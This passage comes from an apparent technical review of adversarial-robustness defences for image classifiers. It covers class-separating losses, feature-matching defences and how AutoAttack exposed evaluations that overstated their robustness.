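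### Later tests of AutoAttack

In *Less Is More?* (2025), Melis, Scionis and colleagues measured what each part of AutoAttack contributes. They ran the parts in order on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, giving each part only the images that had survived the earlier ones. Three of their four models were robust models from RobustBench, and the fourth used the activation function that keeps only the largest outputs. The table gives the share of images broken for one of the robust models and for the fourth model, at a budget of 8/255.

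| Attacks run so far | Robust model | Queries per image, robust model | Model with masked gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 28.6% | 196 | 64.3% |
| + Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | 32.2% | 1,440 | 75.6% |
| + FAB | 32.2% | 3,290 | 75.6% |
| + Square Attack | 32.2% | 6,683 | 86.5% |

On the three robust models, the two versions of Auto-PGD accounted for nearly all of the full set's successful attacks, with about a fifth of the computation. Melis and colleagues recommend using only these two attacks on standard robust models and running the full set when gradient masking is suspected. Most pairing defences are such cases. On the model with masked gradients, leaving out Square Attack would have overstated accuracy by about 11 points. FAB added nothing in this test, but one such model is not enough to show that it never would.

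Many evaluators already run shortened versions, partly because the full test is slow. Xie, Zheng and colleagues note that it often takes longer than training the model. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB, reduces the number of steps from 100 to 40 and uses a quarter of the CIFAR test images, but acknowledges that the shortened test misses some borderline images. Such shortcuts are reasonable for comparing similar models but risky for testing a new kind of loss. Using only plain PGD can be much less reliable. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), a CIFAR-10 network had 51.31% accuracy under 50 steps of PGD and 42.43% under AutoAttack.

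A better objective can make up for a simpler optimiser. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that a standard optimiser with its BETA objective, using no restarts or special step-size rule, gives the same robustness estimates as AutoAttack. This fits the earlier finding that changing the loss mattered more than changing the step size.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) cites earlier complaints that AutoAttack's adversarial images are easy to detect and that its results depend on image resolution. The first complaint matters for a system that includes a detector, but it does not affect a claim about the accuracy of a classifier that must answer for every image within the budget.

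In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) object that AutoAttack tests a single budget, does not show how far its result is from the worst case, and cannot be adjusted to the computation available. Varying the $L_\infty$ budget on ImageNet moved all ten models by at least two places in the ranking. They also built sets of attacks that search for the smallest successful change to each image, and compared them with AutoAttack on 13 models that they had not used to choose the attacks. With Euclidean budgets, the new sets were at least as strong as AutoAttack on all 13 models and lowered accuracy by 1.5 points more on average. At the standard $L_\infty$ budgets, AutoAttack lowered accuracy by 0.2 points more on average.

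For adversarially trained models under $L_\infty$ attacks, AutoAttack is therefore nearly as strong as the best general-purpose tests available. The comparison does not establish this for models with masked gradients, because all the attacks in the new sets follow gradients. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

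## Defences that separate classes in the hidden layers, 2018 to 2020

While a pairing loss pulls together two versions of one image, a related group of defences pulls all the images of a class towards a central point in feature space and pushes the centres of different classes apart. The aim is to separate the classes so widely that an attacker can't move an image's features far enough to change the decision. Two teams published defences of this kind in 2019, and both tested them with attacks on the defence's own training loss. AutoAttack later reduced a network from each team to less than 0.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

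### The prototype conformity loss

Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks*, argue that adversarial examples exist mainly because networks place images of different classes close together in feature space. Their prototype conformity loss gives each class $j$ a central point $c_j$, called its prototype, which the network learns during training. If image $i$ has features $h_i$ and label $y_i$, and there are $k$ classes, the loss is

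$$\sum_i \Big\{ \lVert h_i - c_{y_i}\rVert_2 \;-\; \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\neq y_i}\big(\lVert h_i - c_j\rVert_2 + \lVert c_{y_i} - c_j\rVert_2\big)\Big\}.$$

The first distance pulls an image's features towards the centre of its class. The two subtracted distances push the features away from the other centres and the centres away from each other.

On CIFAR-10, Mustafa and colleagues trained a ResNet-110 with cross-entropy for 200 epochs, then with cross-entropy and the new loss for another 300. They applied the new loss at three depths, using small side branches to turn the activations at the earlier depths into shorter vectors. Under ten-step PGD with a budget of 0.03, accuracy was 0.01% without the new loss, 13.6% with it at the last hidden layer only, 20.7% at the last two depths and 27.2% at all three. Applying it only after the first layer gave no protection and lowered clean accuracy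 from 90.8% to 74.3%.

The formula has two weaknesses. One is that it rewards sheer size. Doubling every feature and every centre doubles the loss, so once the loss is negative, the network can keep lowering it by making its features larger. The classes are then no better separated relative to their spread. (A pairing loss has the opposite bias, towards small logits.)

The other weakness is that the loss rewards the average distance to the wrong classes, but an attacker only needs to reach the nearest one. Suppose the centres of eight of the nine wrong classes are 10 units away and the ninth is 1 unit away. The average is 9, so the loss scores this arrangement as better than one with all nine centres 8 units away, although the second would be much harder to attack.

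### Regions that do not overlap

Mustafa and colleagues justify the loss geometrically. The features an image can have after any allowed change form a region of feature space. They argue that if the regions of images from different classes never overlap, no allowed change can make one class look like another.

Let $\lambda$ be the largest distance from the centre of such a region to the edge of a convex shape enclosing it. By their Proposition 2, if the two closest samples from different classes are more than $2\lambda$ apart, there is a decision boundary with guaranteed robustness within the budget. The reasoning is that each region fits inside a ball of radius $\lambda$, and two such balls cannot touch if their centres are more than $2\lambda$ apart.

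Like the margin condition for logits, this is only useful with an upper bound on how far an attack can move the features, and running an attack gives only a lower bound. Suppose the closest samples are 10 units apart and a ten-step attack moves the features by at most 4. The condition seems to hold, because 10 is more than twice 4. If a longer attack can move the features by 6, the regions may overlap and the guarantee is lost. Mustafa and colleagues did not calculate an upper bound on $\lambda$ for their networks, so the proposition does not certify any of them.

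Even a correct value of $\lambda$ would not show that the network is robust. If the regions are separate, some boundary could keep the classes apart, but the boundary the network learned may run through one of them. The distance between the closest pair of training samples is also a poor guide to test images, which may lie nearer to another class.

### The original tests

The best results came from combining the loss with adversarial training on a mixture of clean and perturbed images. A network trained this way had 91.9% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images and 46.7% under PGD, compared with the 43.7% reported in the same paper for the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues.

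Mustafa and colleagues also ran an adaptive attack that maximised the sum of the cross-entropy and prototype conformity losses, with access to the learned centres. Accuracy fell only from 46.7% to 44.75% for the network with adversarial training, and from 27.2% to 27.09% for the one without. These drops may be partly due to a larger perturbation budget, which the paper gives as 8/255 for the adaptive attack and 0.03 (7.65/255) for the original one.

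The defence also passed three checks for gradient masking. Iterative attacks did better than one-step attacks, white-box attacks better than black-box ones, and accuracy fell to zero as the perturbation budget grew. These checks would catch an attack that fails badly, but not one that stops too early. Ten-step PGD can easily beat FGSM and still miss most of the adversarial examples that a hundred steps would find.

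Two other results should have raised doubts. Adding PGD-based adversarial training increased clean accuracy from 90.45% to 91.89%, whereas adversarial training normally lowers it. On MNIST, the combined defence kept only 39.8% accuracy under PGD at a budget of 0.3, while Mądry and colleagues' network had kept 89.3% under a much longer attack. The paper's table comparing defences on MNIST leaves out that network. A training attack that was too weak would explain both results, and Tramèr and colleagues found this problem in several other defences.

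### What the joint attack missed

Croce and Hein tested a public version of the model at 8/255. AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 0.28%, compared with a reported 32.32%. One run of Auto-PGD on plain cross-entropy reduced accuracy to 8.16%.

It is not entirely clear which version they tested, because they describe it in their appendix only as the available ResNet-110 and do not say whether its training included adversarial images. Its clean accuracy of 89.16% and reported robust accuracy of 32.32% do not match any row in the preprint by Mustafa and colleagues. The robust accuracy is closer to the preprint's results without adversarial training (27.2% to 33.2% under iterative attacks that maximise cross-entropy) than to those with PGD-based adversarial training (46.0% to 49.3%). The result therefore refutes the claim that separating the classes is enough, but does not directly measure the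 robustness of the network behind the 46.7% figure.

The joint attack had changed the loss but kept the same short search. With ten steps of a tenth of the budget each, a colour value can move by at most one budget in total. The allowed range is two budgets wide, and PGD starts from a random point within it. A value that starts half a budget below its original level can end at most half a budget above it, even if every step goes in the right direction. Each step in the wrong direction leaves the value two steps lower than it would otherwise have been.

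Croce and Hein's comparisons of PGD settings show how much the step size mattered. PGD on cross-entropy with 100 of the same small steps and five restarts left 17.0% accuracy, while steps of twice the budget left 4.4%. Switching to the margin loss made little difference, leaving 18.3% with small steps and 4.4% with large ones. Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss, which aims at each wrong class in turn, lowered accuracy further, to 1.1%.

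Square Attack would have misleadingly seemed to confirm the ten-step result, because it left 33.9% accuracy, slightly more than the figure originally reported.

### The Max-Mahalanobis centre loss

Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*, also gather each class around a centre, but they fix the centres before training. Their Max-Mahalanobis centre (MMC) loss replaces cross-entropy altogether:

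$$L_{\text{MMC}}(x,y) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert h(x) - \mu_y \rVert_2^2.$$

The centres $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_k$ all have the same length, set to 10 in the main experiments, and their directions make the smallest angle between any two as large as possible. Three centres form an equilateral triangle, and four form a regular tetrahedron. The classifier picks the class whose centre is nearest to the image's features.

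The earlier centre loss learns its centres during training, and if it is used alone, the features and centres can all shrink to zero. The MMC loss avoids this by fixing the centres, so shrinking the features only moves them away from their centres.

The design follows from an argument about data. Earlier theoretical work had suggested that robust classifiers need many more training examples than ordinary ones. Pang and colleagues could not add examples, so they tried to pack the existing ones more densely in feature space. They define the density near a point as the number of training images per unit of volume, and show that for an image of class $k$ with loss $C$ it is proportional to

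$$\frac{N_k\,p_k(C)}{C^{(d-1)/2}},$$

where $N_k$ is the number of training images in the class, $p_k$ describes how their losses are distributed, and $d$ is the number of feature dimensions. As the loss approaches zero, the images crowd into a tiny volume around the centre. Cross-entropy depends only on differences between logits, so it does not control this density directly.

The theorem describes where the network maps the training images. It doesn't limit how far a small change to an image can move its features, so a network could map every clean image close to the right centre and still map the perturbed copies to the wrong one.

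The loss also has a close connection to logit pairing. If training pulls both a clean image $x$ and its perturbed copy $x'$ towards the same centre, then

$$\lVert h(x)-\mu_y\rVert^2 + \lVert h(x')-\mu_y\rVert^2 \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert h(x)-h(x')\rVert^2,$$

so a low loss on both images forces their features to be close. Pang and colleagues therefore describe adversarial training with the MMC loss as equivalent to a stronger variant such as ALP. As with ALP, the bound applies only to the perturbed copies that the inner attack produces.

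### Pang and colleagues' own attacks

On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-32 trained with the MMC loss and no adversarial images had 92.7% accuracy on clean images and 24.8% under 50-step PGD at 8/255. Under the same attack, accuracy was 3.6% with ordinary training, 4.3% with the earlier centre loss, and 9.7% with a 2018 method that combined the same fixed centres with a softmax. Replacing MMC's evenly spread centres with random ones lowered its accuracy under attack from 24.8% to 18.4%. A deeper ResNet-110 reached 31.4%.

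Pang and colleagues adapted PGD to their loss, although Tramèr and colleagues write that the original evaluation did not include adaptive attacks. The untargeted version pushed an image's features away from the correct centre, and the targeted version pulled them towards the centre of a chosen wrong class. Pang and colleagues also ran 100 and 200 steps and found that accuracy had levelled off by 50.

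The untargeted attack had a different flaw, which Tramèr and colleagues call an inconsistent loss. Moving features away from the right centre does not necessarily bring them closer to a wrong one. With ten classes and centres of length 10, neighbouring centres are about 14.9 units apart. Features that move 7.5 units straight towards another centre cross the boundary and are misclassified. Features that move 10 units directly away from the origin have a higher loss but are still classified correctly.

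The targeted attack does not have this flaw, but it tried only one wrong class per image and left 26.6% accuracy. Testing a single target can greatly overstate a defence's robustness. If attacks on different targets failed independently, trying four would reduce accuracy from 26.6% to 0.5%, although real failures are not independent.

Pang and colleagues took their SPSA results as evidence against gradient masking. Accuracy under this black-box attack fell from 57% to 41% and then to 37% as they used more samples to estimate each gradient. They described this as convergence to the white-box result. But SPSA also follows the gradient, so it can fail for the same reasons as PGD.

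The MMC network did less well in another of their tests, where its robustness was much closer to that of an ordinary network than to that of an adversarially trained one. They used a Carlini–Wagner attack to search for the smallest Euclidean change that caused an error, this time comparing the distance to the correct centre with the distance to the nearest wrong one. The average change was 0.07 for the ordinary network, 0.17 for the MMC network and 0.63 for the adversarially trained one.

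### A better loss breaks the defence

As described earlier, Tramèr and colleagues found that the correct logit was usually near 0 and the others near −200. These values follow from the geometry. The squared distance between two centres is

$$\lVert \mu_i - \mu_j\rVert^2 = 2 \cdot 10^2 \cdot \frac{10}{9} \approx 222,$$

so if the logits are negative squared distances, an image whose features lie exactly at its own centre has a correct logit of 0 and nine wrong logits of −222. The better the network fits its training loss, the more completely the cross-entropy gradient vanishes.

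Tramèr and colleagues' attack, which reduced accuracy to below 0.5%, used the same loss for a single target as Pang and colleagues' targeted attack. The clearest difference is that Tramèr and colleagues tried every wrong class as the target.

Croce and Hein obtained a similar result on the ResNet-110 without designing an attack for it. Auto-PGD on cross-entropy left 89.48% accuracy, compared with 93.52% on clean images. Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss and the boundary attack FAB each left 0.00%. Square Attack left 35.8%, again close to the reported accuracy.

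The table compares the two defences with adversarially trained networks, using Croce and Hein's results for PGD with 100 steps and five restarts. Small steps are a tenth of the budget and large steps are twice the budget.

| CIFAR-10 network | Cross-entropy, small steps | Cross-entropy, large steps | Margin loss, small steps | Margin loss, large steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype conformity | 17.0% | 4.4% | 18.3% | 4.4% | 0.28% |
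| MMC | 85.7% | 85.7% | 1.9% | 1.4% | 0.00% |
| MMC with adversarial training | 56.0% | 56.2% | 44.4% | 45.8% | 43.48% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 44.9% | 46.5% | 46.0% | 47.5% | 44.04% |

The success of attacks on the prototype conformity network depended on the step size and hardly at all on the choice of loss. Replacing cross-entropy with the margin loss removed almost all of the MMC network's apparent robustness, while the step size made little difference. An evaluator who had learned from the first network to use larger steps would therefore still have missed the weakness in the second.

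Tramèr and colleagues contacted the designers of all thirteen defences in their study before publishing. All but one team acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the other, which the paper does not name, did not reply.

### Separated classes in ordinary networks

Later work on *neural collapse* helps to explain why well-separated classes offer so little protection. When an ordinary network keeps training after it classifies every training image correctly, the features of each class shrink towards a single point, and the points for different classes spread out as evenly as possible. For ten classes, the angle between any two of these points, measured from their common centre, approaches 96.4 degrees. Cross-entropy produces this arrangement without any special loss, and it is the same one that Pang and colleagues imposed by hand.

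In *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023) examined how these clusters respond to attack. They trained a VGG network and a ResNet-18 for 400 epochs on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, then perturbed the training images. Random noise about the same size as the adversarial perturbation hardly disturbed the clusters. PGD with a budget of 8/255 moved the features from one cluster almost directly to another, which Su and colleagues call "cluster leaping". Targeted attacks succeeded on every image, and the features ended up pointing in nearly the same direction as the target class's centre.

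Mustafa and colleagues' argument holds only if the clusters are far apart relative to how far a small change to the image can move its features. In these networks, an attack could move the features from one cluster to another.

With adversarial training, the clean and perturbed training images clustered around the same centres, although the perturbed ones were more spread out. But tight clusters were not necessary for robustness either. Networks trained with TRADES, which compares output probabilities, were robust with features about ten times less tightly clustered by the same measure. The clusters were also much looser on test images than on training images, most of all in the adversarially trained networks. This is a further problem for any guarantee based on the positions of training samples.

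### Class separation with adversarial training

A network trained with the MMC loss and adversarial training kept 43.48% accuracy under AutoAttack, instead of the reported 55.0%. The network of Mądry and colleagues, trained with cross-entropy, kept 44.04% and was more accurate on clean images, at 87.1% compared with 80.9%. It was a WideResNet-34-10, which is much larger than the ResNet-32 used with the MMC loss, so the comparison slightly favours cross-entropy. However, Croce and Hein also tested a ResNet-18 from another adversarial training paper, and it kept 43.21%.

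The best control would be the same ResNet-32 trained on adversarial images with cross-entropy. Pang and colleagues trained one, and its accuracy under their own 50-step attack was 53.9%, 1.1 points lower than with the MMC loss. Croce and Hein did not test this network, so the centres may have added a little robustness or taken some away.

A much larger gain in the original paper was probably due to gradient masking. When the inner attack was targeted, doubling the budget from 8/255 to 16/255 lowered the cross-entropy network's accuracy from 47.8% to 16.0%, but the MMC network's accuracy fell only from 53.5% to 45.1%. Such a small drop probably means that the attack on the MMC network failed to exploit the larger budget.

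Later work kept the idea of separate centres but changed how to obtain them. *Deep Repulsive Prototypes for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) fixes the centres before training, as Pang and colleagues did, and notes that Mustafa and colleagues' distance term had not been enough without similar constraints on the hidden layers. *Towards Robust Fine-grained Recognition by Maximal Separation of Discriminative Features* (2020) combines separated prototypes with a fast form of adversarial training for tasks such as telling similar car models apart. On a set of car photographs, this method was more robust in every test than an adversarially trained baseline that also used prototypes. The paper attributes this to the large distance between prototypes, because attacks weakened the match with the correct prototypes without moving the features over to other prototypes. But the attack had failed on the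 images used to illustrate this, so they cannot show whether distance was the reason.

Measurements in *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) suggest that the distance between classes does not reliably indicate robustness. In a ResNet-18 trained with cross-entropy on a reduced version of ImageNet, the smallest separation between classes fell from 1.64 on clean test images to 0.89 on adversarial ones. In an adversarially trained network, it fell by a similar proportion, from 2.11 to 1.10. Yet the cross-entropy network classified only 4% of the adversarial images correctly, while the adversarially trained network classified 83% correctly.

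## Defences that match clean and perturbed features, 2019 to 2020

Three defences from 2019 and 2020 compare the features of perturbed images with those of clean images, whereas the prototype and centre losses compare an image's features with a central point for its class. Under AutoAttack, ordinary adversarial training with an added triplet loss scored less than three points below its reported accuracy. Feature scattering, which perturbs training images in one step without using their labels, scored 24 points below its reported accuracy. Bit-plane feature consistency uses no attack during training. Its reported robustness was much lower than that of the other two, and the only tests supporting it are by its designers.

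### A triplet loss on adversarial images

Mao, Zhong and colleagues (2019), in *Metric Learning for Adversarial Robustness*, began by plotting where attacks move an image's features. In an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network, the features of adversarial truck images that the network mistook for birds fell in the middle of the cluster of real birds. Adversarial training and ALP moved some of them out of that cluster, but most stayed inside.

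Their remedy compares three images at a time in the last hidden layer: an adversarial image $x'$, a clean image $x_p$ from the same class, and a clean image $x_n$ from another class. The triplet loss is

$$\max\big\{0,\; D(h(x'), h(x_p)) - D(h(x'), h(x_n)) + \alpha\big\}.$$

The loss reaches zero once the adversarial image $x'$ is closer to $x_p$ than to $x_n$ by at least $\alpha$. Because $x_p$ is a randomly chosen member of the class, the network does not have to give $x'$ the same features as its clean original.

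This design avoids two weaknesses of earlier penalties. First, $D$ depends only on the angle between two feature vectors, so the network cannot lower the loss by scaling its features. Second, $x_n$ is the closest wrong-class image in a sampled batch, whereas the loss of Mustafa and colleagues averaged over all the wrong classes. When Mao and colleagues chose $x_n$ at random instead, accuracy fell from 51.6% to 49.9% under one run of 20-step PGD, and from 50.0% to 45.6% with 20 restarts.

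The rest of the method is close to standard adversarial training. PGD maximises the cross-entropy loss to produce $x'$, and the classification loss is computed only on these adversarial images. Mao and colleagues left the triplet term out of the inner attack to save computation.

At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the network trained with the triplet loss kept 50.03% accuracy under 20-step PGD with 20 restarts, compared with 45.21% for adversarial training and 45.98% for ALP on the same architecture. Restarts had reduced ALP's lead over adversarial training from 2.8 points to 0.8. The triplet loss gained much less on Tiny ImageNet, where accuracy under a ten-step attack with the margin loss was 17.5%, compared with 17.3% for adversarial training alone. Its clean accuracy there was 3.9 points lower.

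AutoAttack reduced the triplet network's CIFAR-10 figure by 2.6 points, to 47.41%. In the same tests, Croce and Hein found that the network of Mądry and colleagues lost 3.0 points and ended at 44.04%. The triplet network therefore kept a 3.4-point lead, with slightly lower clean accuracy. The two networks are fairly comparable because Mao and colleagues used the same architecture and training settings. Their adversarially trained baseline was probably the Mądry network itself, since it had the same clean accuracy, 87.14%. However, the lead is smaller than the gap between the Mądry network and another implementation of plain adversarial training, on a ResNet-50, which kept 49.25%.

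The feature measurements also suggest a modest effect. Mao and colleagues took the adversarial images that each network misclassified and measured their average distance from clean images of the class they were mistaken for. With the triplet loss, this distance was 1.09 times the average distance within that class on CIFAR-10, compared with 1.05 times with adversarial training alone. On Tiny ImageNet, both ratios were about 0.99.

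### Scattering the features of a batch

Zhang and Wang (2019), in *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks Using Feature Scattering-based Adversarial Training*, replaced the usual inner attack with feature scattering, which ignores the labels and tries to move the features of a whole batch away from those of the clean batch. An attack that uses the correct label can leave a pattern in the image that reveals the label, and the network may learn to rely on that pattern instead of the picture. Such attacks also push every training image towards the current decision boundary, which might neglect other directions that matter for robustness.

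To measure how far the batch has moved, Zhang and Wang use an optimal-transport distance, the lowest total cost of matching one set of points to another:

$$\mathcal{D} = \min_{T} \sum_{i,j} T_{ij}\, c(x_i, x'_j), \qquad c(x_i, x'_j) = 1 - \cos\big(f(x_i), f(x'_j)\big).$$

$T_{ij}$ is the amount of weight that matches clean image $i$ with perturbed image $j$, and every image has a fixed total weight. $f(x)$ is the network's output just before the softmax. The inner attack starts from a random point within the budget and takes one step of size $\epsilon$ to increase $\mathcal{D}$. Training then lowers the cross-entropy on the perturbed images, with label smoothing of strength 0.5. The training loss has no term that compares the clean and perturbed features, so any matching between them is indirect.

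The distance $\mathcal{D}$ can miss the most damaging changes because it allows any perturbed image to match any clean one. Suppose a batch has two images from different classes, with outputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a perturbation swaps these outputs exactly. The classifier gets both images wrong, but $\mathcal{D}$ is zero because each perturbed image matches the other clean image. If each image had to match its own clean copy, the average distance would be 1. An attack that maximises $\mathcal{D}$ is therefore not steered towards such a swap, and training may not include the images a real attacker would use.

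The reported accuracy under attack was far above that of ordinary adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the network had 90.0% accuracy on clean images, 68.6% under 100 steps of PGD with cross-entropy, and 60.6% when PGD used the margin loss. An adversarially trained network had 44.8% and 45.4% under the same two attacks.

Those figures already gave reason to doubt the reported robustness. Accuracy under the two attack losses differed by 0.6 points on the adversarially trained network but by 8.0 on the new one, and on CIFAR-100 the difference was 15.6 points. On SVHN, increasing the number of PGD steps from 20 to 100 lowered accuracy from 62.9% to 52.0%, so the shorter attack had stopped much too early. Zhang and Wang instead relied on a black-box test, in which accuracy stayed at or above 79.8% on images made for other networks, but this shows only that the transferred images were weak.

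### What the gap between attack losses reveals

Croce and Hein's results for feature scattering depended heavily on what the attack maximised. The table compares them with results for the triplet network and for the network of Mądry and colleagues. AutoAttack includes all of these attacks except the untargeted version of Auto-PGD with the DLR loss.

| Attack on CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Feature scattering | Triplet loss | Mądry and colleagues |
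|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 64.42% | 49.65% | 44.75% |
| Auto-PGD, untargeted DLR | 48.96% | 50.33% | 46.03% |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | 37.29% | 47.44% | 44.28% |
| FAB, targeted | 38.48% | 47.91% | 44.75% |
| Square Attack | 59.12% | 56.98% | 53.10% |
| AutoAttack | 36.64% | 47.41% | 44.04% |

An evaluator who used only cross-entropy would have put feature scattering about 20 points ahead of the network of Mądry and colleagues, when it was really about seven points behind.

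Large logits had caused a similar gap in the network with fixed class centres, but they are an unlikely cause here. With ten classes, label smoothing at 0.5 asks the network to give the correct class a probability of 0.5 and each wrong class 1/18. If the network does so, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

$$\nabla_x L = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\tfrac{1}{9}\sum_{j \neq y} \nabla_x z_j - \nabla_x z_y\Big).$$

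This gradient is still nonzero, but it points towards the average of nine wrong classes. If those classes pull the image in different directions, their contributions largely cancel and the attack does little except lower the correct logit. A targeted attack replaces the average with a single class. This fits the table, where trying the wrong classes one at a time lowered accuracy by nearly 12 points more than the untargeted DLR attack did. For the network of Mądry and colleagues, the difference was less than two points.

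Ma and colleagues found that switching from cross-entropy to the margin loss did not by itself strengthen the attack. With 100 small steps and five restarts, PGD left 69.4% accuracy with cross-entropy and 69.6% with the margin loss. Maximising the largest wrong logit alone worked better than maximising the whole margin, a sign of what they call imbalanced gradients, where one part of the loss outweighs the other and misdirects the attack.

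They suspected that label smoothing was a common cause. Smoothing at 0.5 raised an ordinarily trained network's accuracy under PGD from 0% to 10.9%, but their own attack still reduced it to 0%. They also tested two other defences that use label smoothing, adversarial interpolation and bilateral adversarial training, which had 73.1% and 61.2% accuracy under PGD. AutoAttack reduced both to between 36% and 37%, as it did feature scattering. Since the three methods perturb their training images in different ways, smoothing probably accounts for much of the gap between PGD and AutoAttack accuracy that all three share.

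Black-box attacks would not have exposed the problem reliably. Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, found that feature scattering kept 67.0% accuracy under SPSA, nearly the same as the 67.5% under PGD. Doubling the perturbation budget from 8/255 to 16/255 was more revealing, because it lowered accuracy under PGD by only six points, to 61.5%, whereas nine published defences without clear signs of gradient masking each lost at least 26 points.

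The remaining robustness is probably real. The targeted DLR attack, FAB and the strongest set of attacks that Ma and colleagues assembled use different methods, but all left robust accuracy between 36% and 39%.

### Pairing an image with a coarser copy

Addepalli, Vivek and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Achieving Adversarial Robustness by Enforcing Feature Consistency Across Bit Planes*, did without adversarial images in training. Each colour value in an ordinary image is an eight-bit number, whose high bits carry the coarse picture and whose low bits carry fine detail. Small perturbations act mostly on the low bits. The defence therefore trains the network to give similar logits to an image and to a coarsely quantised copy $q(x)$:

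$$L(\theta, x, y) + \lambda\,\lVert z(x) - z(q(x)) \rVert_2^2.$$

On CIFAR-10, the quantisation adds random noise of up to 8 levels in either direction, rounds the value down to a multiple of 32 and then adds 16. A colour value of 100 becomes 112 with probability 3/4 and 80 otherwise. The noise keeps values near the edge of a rounding interval from always rounding the same way. A value can move by up to 24 levels, three times the usual attack budget, but the random noise and the rounding determine the direction. The weight $\lambda$ starts at 1 and increases ninefold every 25 epochs, reaching 729.

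Addepalli and colleagues argue that the penalty reduces the network's Lipschitz constant near each image. However, training averages the penalty over random quantised copies, while the Lipschitz constant depends on the worst case among nearby images.

They claimed less robustness than adversarial training provides, but faster training. Their ResNet-18 had 82.4% clean accuracy and 34.4% accuracy under 1,000 steps of PGD at 8/255. An adversarially trained ResNet-18 had 82.7% and 47.0%, but each epoch of its training took 3.7 times as long.

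Bit planes contributed only a small part of the result. When Addepalli and colleagues paired each image with a copy containing uniform noise of up to 8 levels, without quantisation, the network still kept 31.9% accuracy. Replacing squared differences between logits with absolute ones raised clean accuracy to 92.1% and accuracy under 1,000 steps of PGD to 35.9%. But on 1,000 test images, 100 restarts lowered this version's accuracy under attack from 37.5% to 24.8%, and Addepalli and colleagues attributed its apparent robustness to gradient masking.

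The squared version passed a similar test, with its accuracy under 50-step PGD falling only from 35.6% to 34.9% with 1,000 restarts. On MNIST, restarts lowered its accuracy from 84.0% to 79.9%, compared with 92.9% to 90.6% for adversarial training.

### Adding the consistency term to the attack

For their adaptive attack, Addepalli and colleagues maximised

$$\lambda_{ce} L(\theta, x', y) + \lambda_g \lVert z(x') - z(q(x')) \rVert_2^2 - \lambda_{LSB} \lVert x' - q(x') \rVert_2^2.$$

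The middle term steers the attack towards images that violate the consistency the network learned. The last term steers it towards images that are already close to their quantised copies, where the defence might have less effect. On CIFAR-10, cross-entropy alone left 34.68% accuracy after 50 steps, and adding the consistency term with equal weight left 34.52%. Addepalli and colleagues considered the difference insignificant. Using the same weight as in training made the attack weaker on the other datasets, with accuracy rising from 67.7% to 78.8% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, and from 85.6% to 91.3% on MNIST.

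They concluded that the network was truly robust, but the experiment is weak evidence for this. The attack's loss is inconsistent because the classifier never computes the logits of the quantised copy at test time. A better attack could still exist even though this one failed to beat cross-entropy.

One set of CIFAR-10 results also looks wrong. When the attack used only the consistency term, the reported accuracy at four weights was 34.6%, 34.4%, 59.2% and 35.3%. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so changing the weight of a loss's only term should have no effect, and on the other two datasets it had almost none. The 59.2% is consistent with those datasets, where the term alone was a poor attack. The lower figures may come from runs that still included cross-entropy.

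A better test would aim a margin or DLR loss at each wrong class in turn. The targeted attacks in the original evaluation tried only one class per image, either a random class or the least likely one, and left more than 63% accuracy. The SPSA attack ran for only five iterations and left 70.5% accuracy, compared with 70.8% for the adversarially trained network, so it was too weak to distinguish the two. The bit-plane network did better against a Carlini–Wagner attack that searched for the smallest successful Euclidean change. The average change was 0.80 for the bit-plane network and 0.70 for the adversarially trained one, but this does not measure accuracy within the $L_\infty$ budget.

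Four of the five designers later helped to develop an attack that uses a similar distance more effectively. The attack, described in *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues, 2020), adds the squared distance between the clean and perturbed images' output probabilities to a margin loss. The distance helps to guide the early steps, but its weight falls steadily to zero, leaving only the margin loss. The attack starts by moving every colour value up or down at random by the full budget, so the distance has a useful gradient from the first step. On ten adversarially trained networks, one run was stronger than one run of any other untargeted attack tested in the paper.

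Neither their main comparison nor Croce and Hein's tests include the bit-plane network, but the main comparison includes an adversarially trained ResNet-18 whose scores match those of the baseline in the bit-plane paper. AutoAttack reduced that network's accuracy to 44.57%, 2.4 points lower than 500 steps of PGD did. A similar drop would leave the bit-plane defence with about 32% accuracy, but networks trained with other logit penalties have lost far more when the attack changed.

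### How the training perturbations relate to the losses

| Defence | Perturbation used in training | Reported accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triplet loss | Several PGD steps on cross-entropy | 50.03% | 47.41% |
| Feature scattering | One step on a batch distance, without labels | 60.6% | 36.64% |
| Bit-plane consistency | Random noise and quantisation | 34.4% | — |

The defence that trained on the strongest attack had the smallest measured drop in accuracy. But using only one step does not explain why feature scattering lost so much, because Croce and Hein tested another network trained with a one-step attack, on cross-entropy, and its accuracy fell only from 46.06% to 43.21%. The inner attack's objective and the heavy label smoothing are more likely causes.

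To isolate the effect of their inner attack, Zhang and Wang replaced it with a label-based attack or random noise and kept all other settings the same. Under a 100-step attack with the margin loss, accuracy was 60.6% with feature scattering, 50.3% with the label-based attack and 26.2% with noise. They concluded that scattering was the main source of the improvement. AutoAttack later reduced the accuracy of the feature-scattering model by more than twice its ten-point lead over the label-based version. The simpler label-based attack was therefore the better inner attack, unless AutoAttack would have reduced that version's accuracy by a similar amount.

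## Pairing combined with adversarial training, 2019 to 2026

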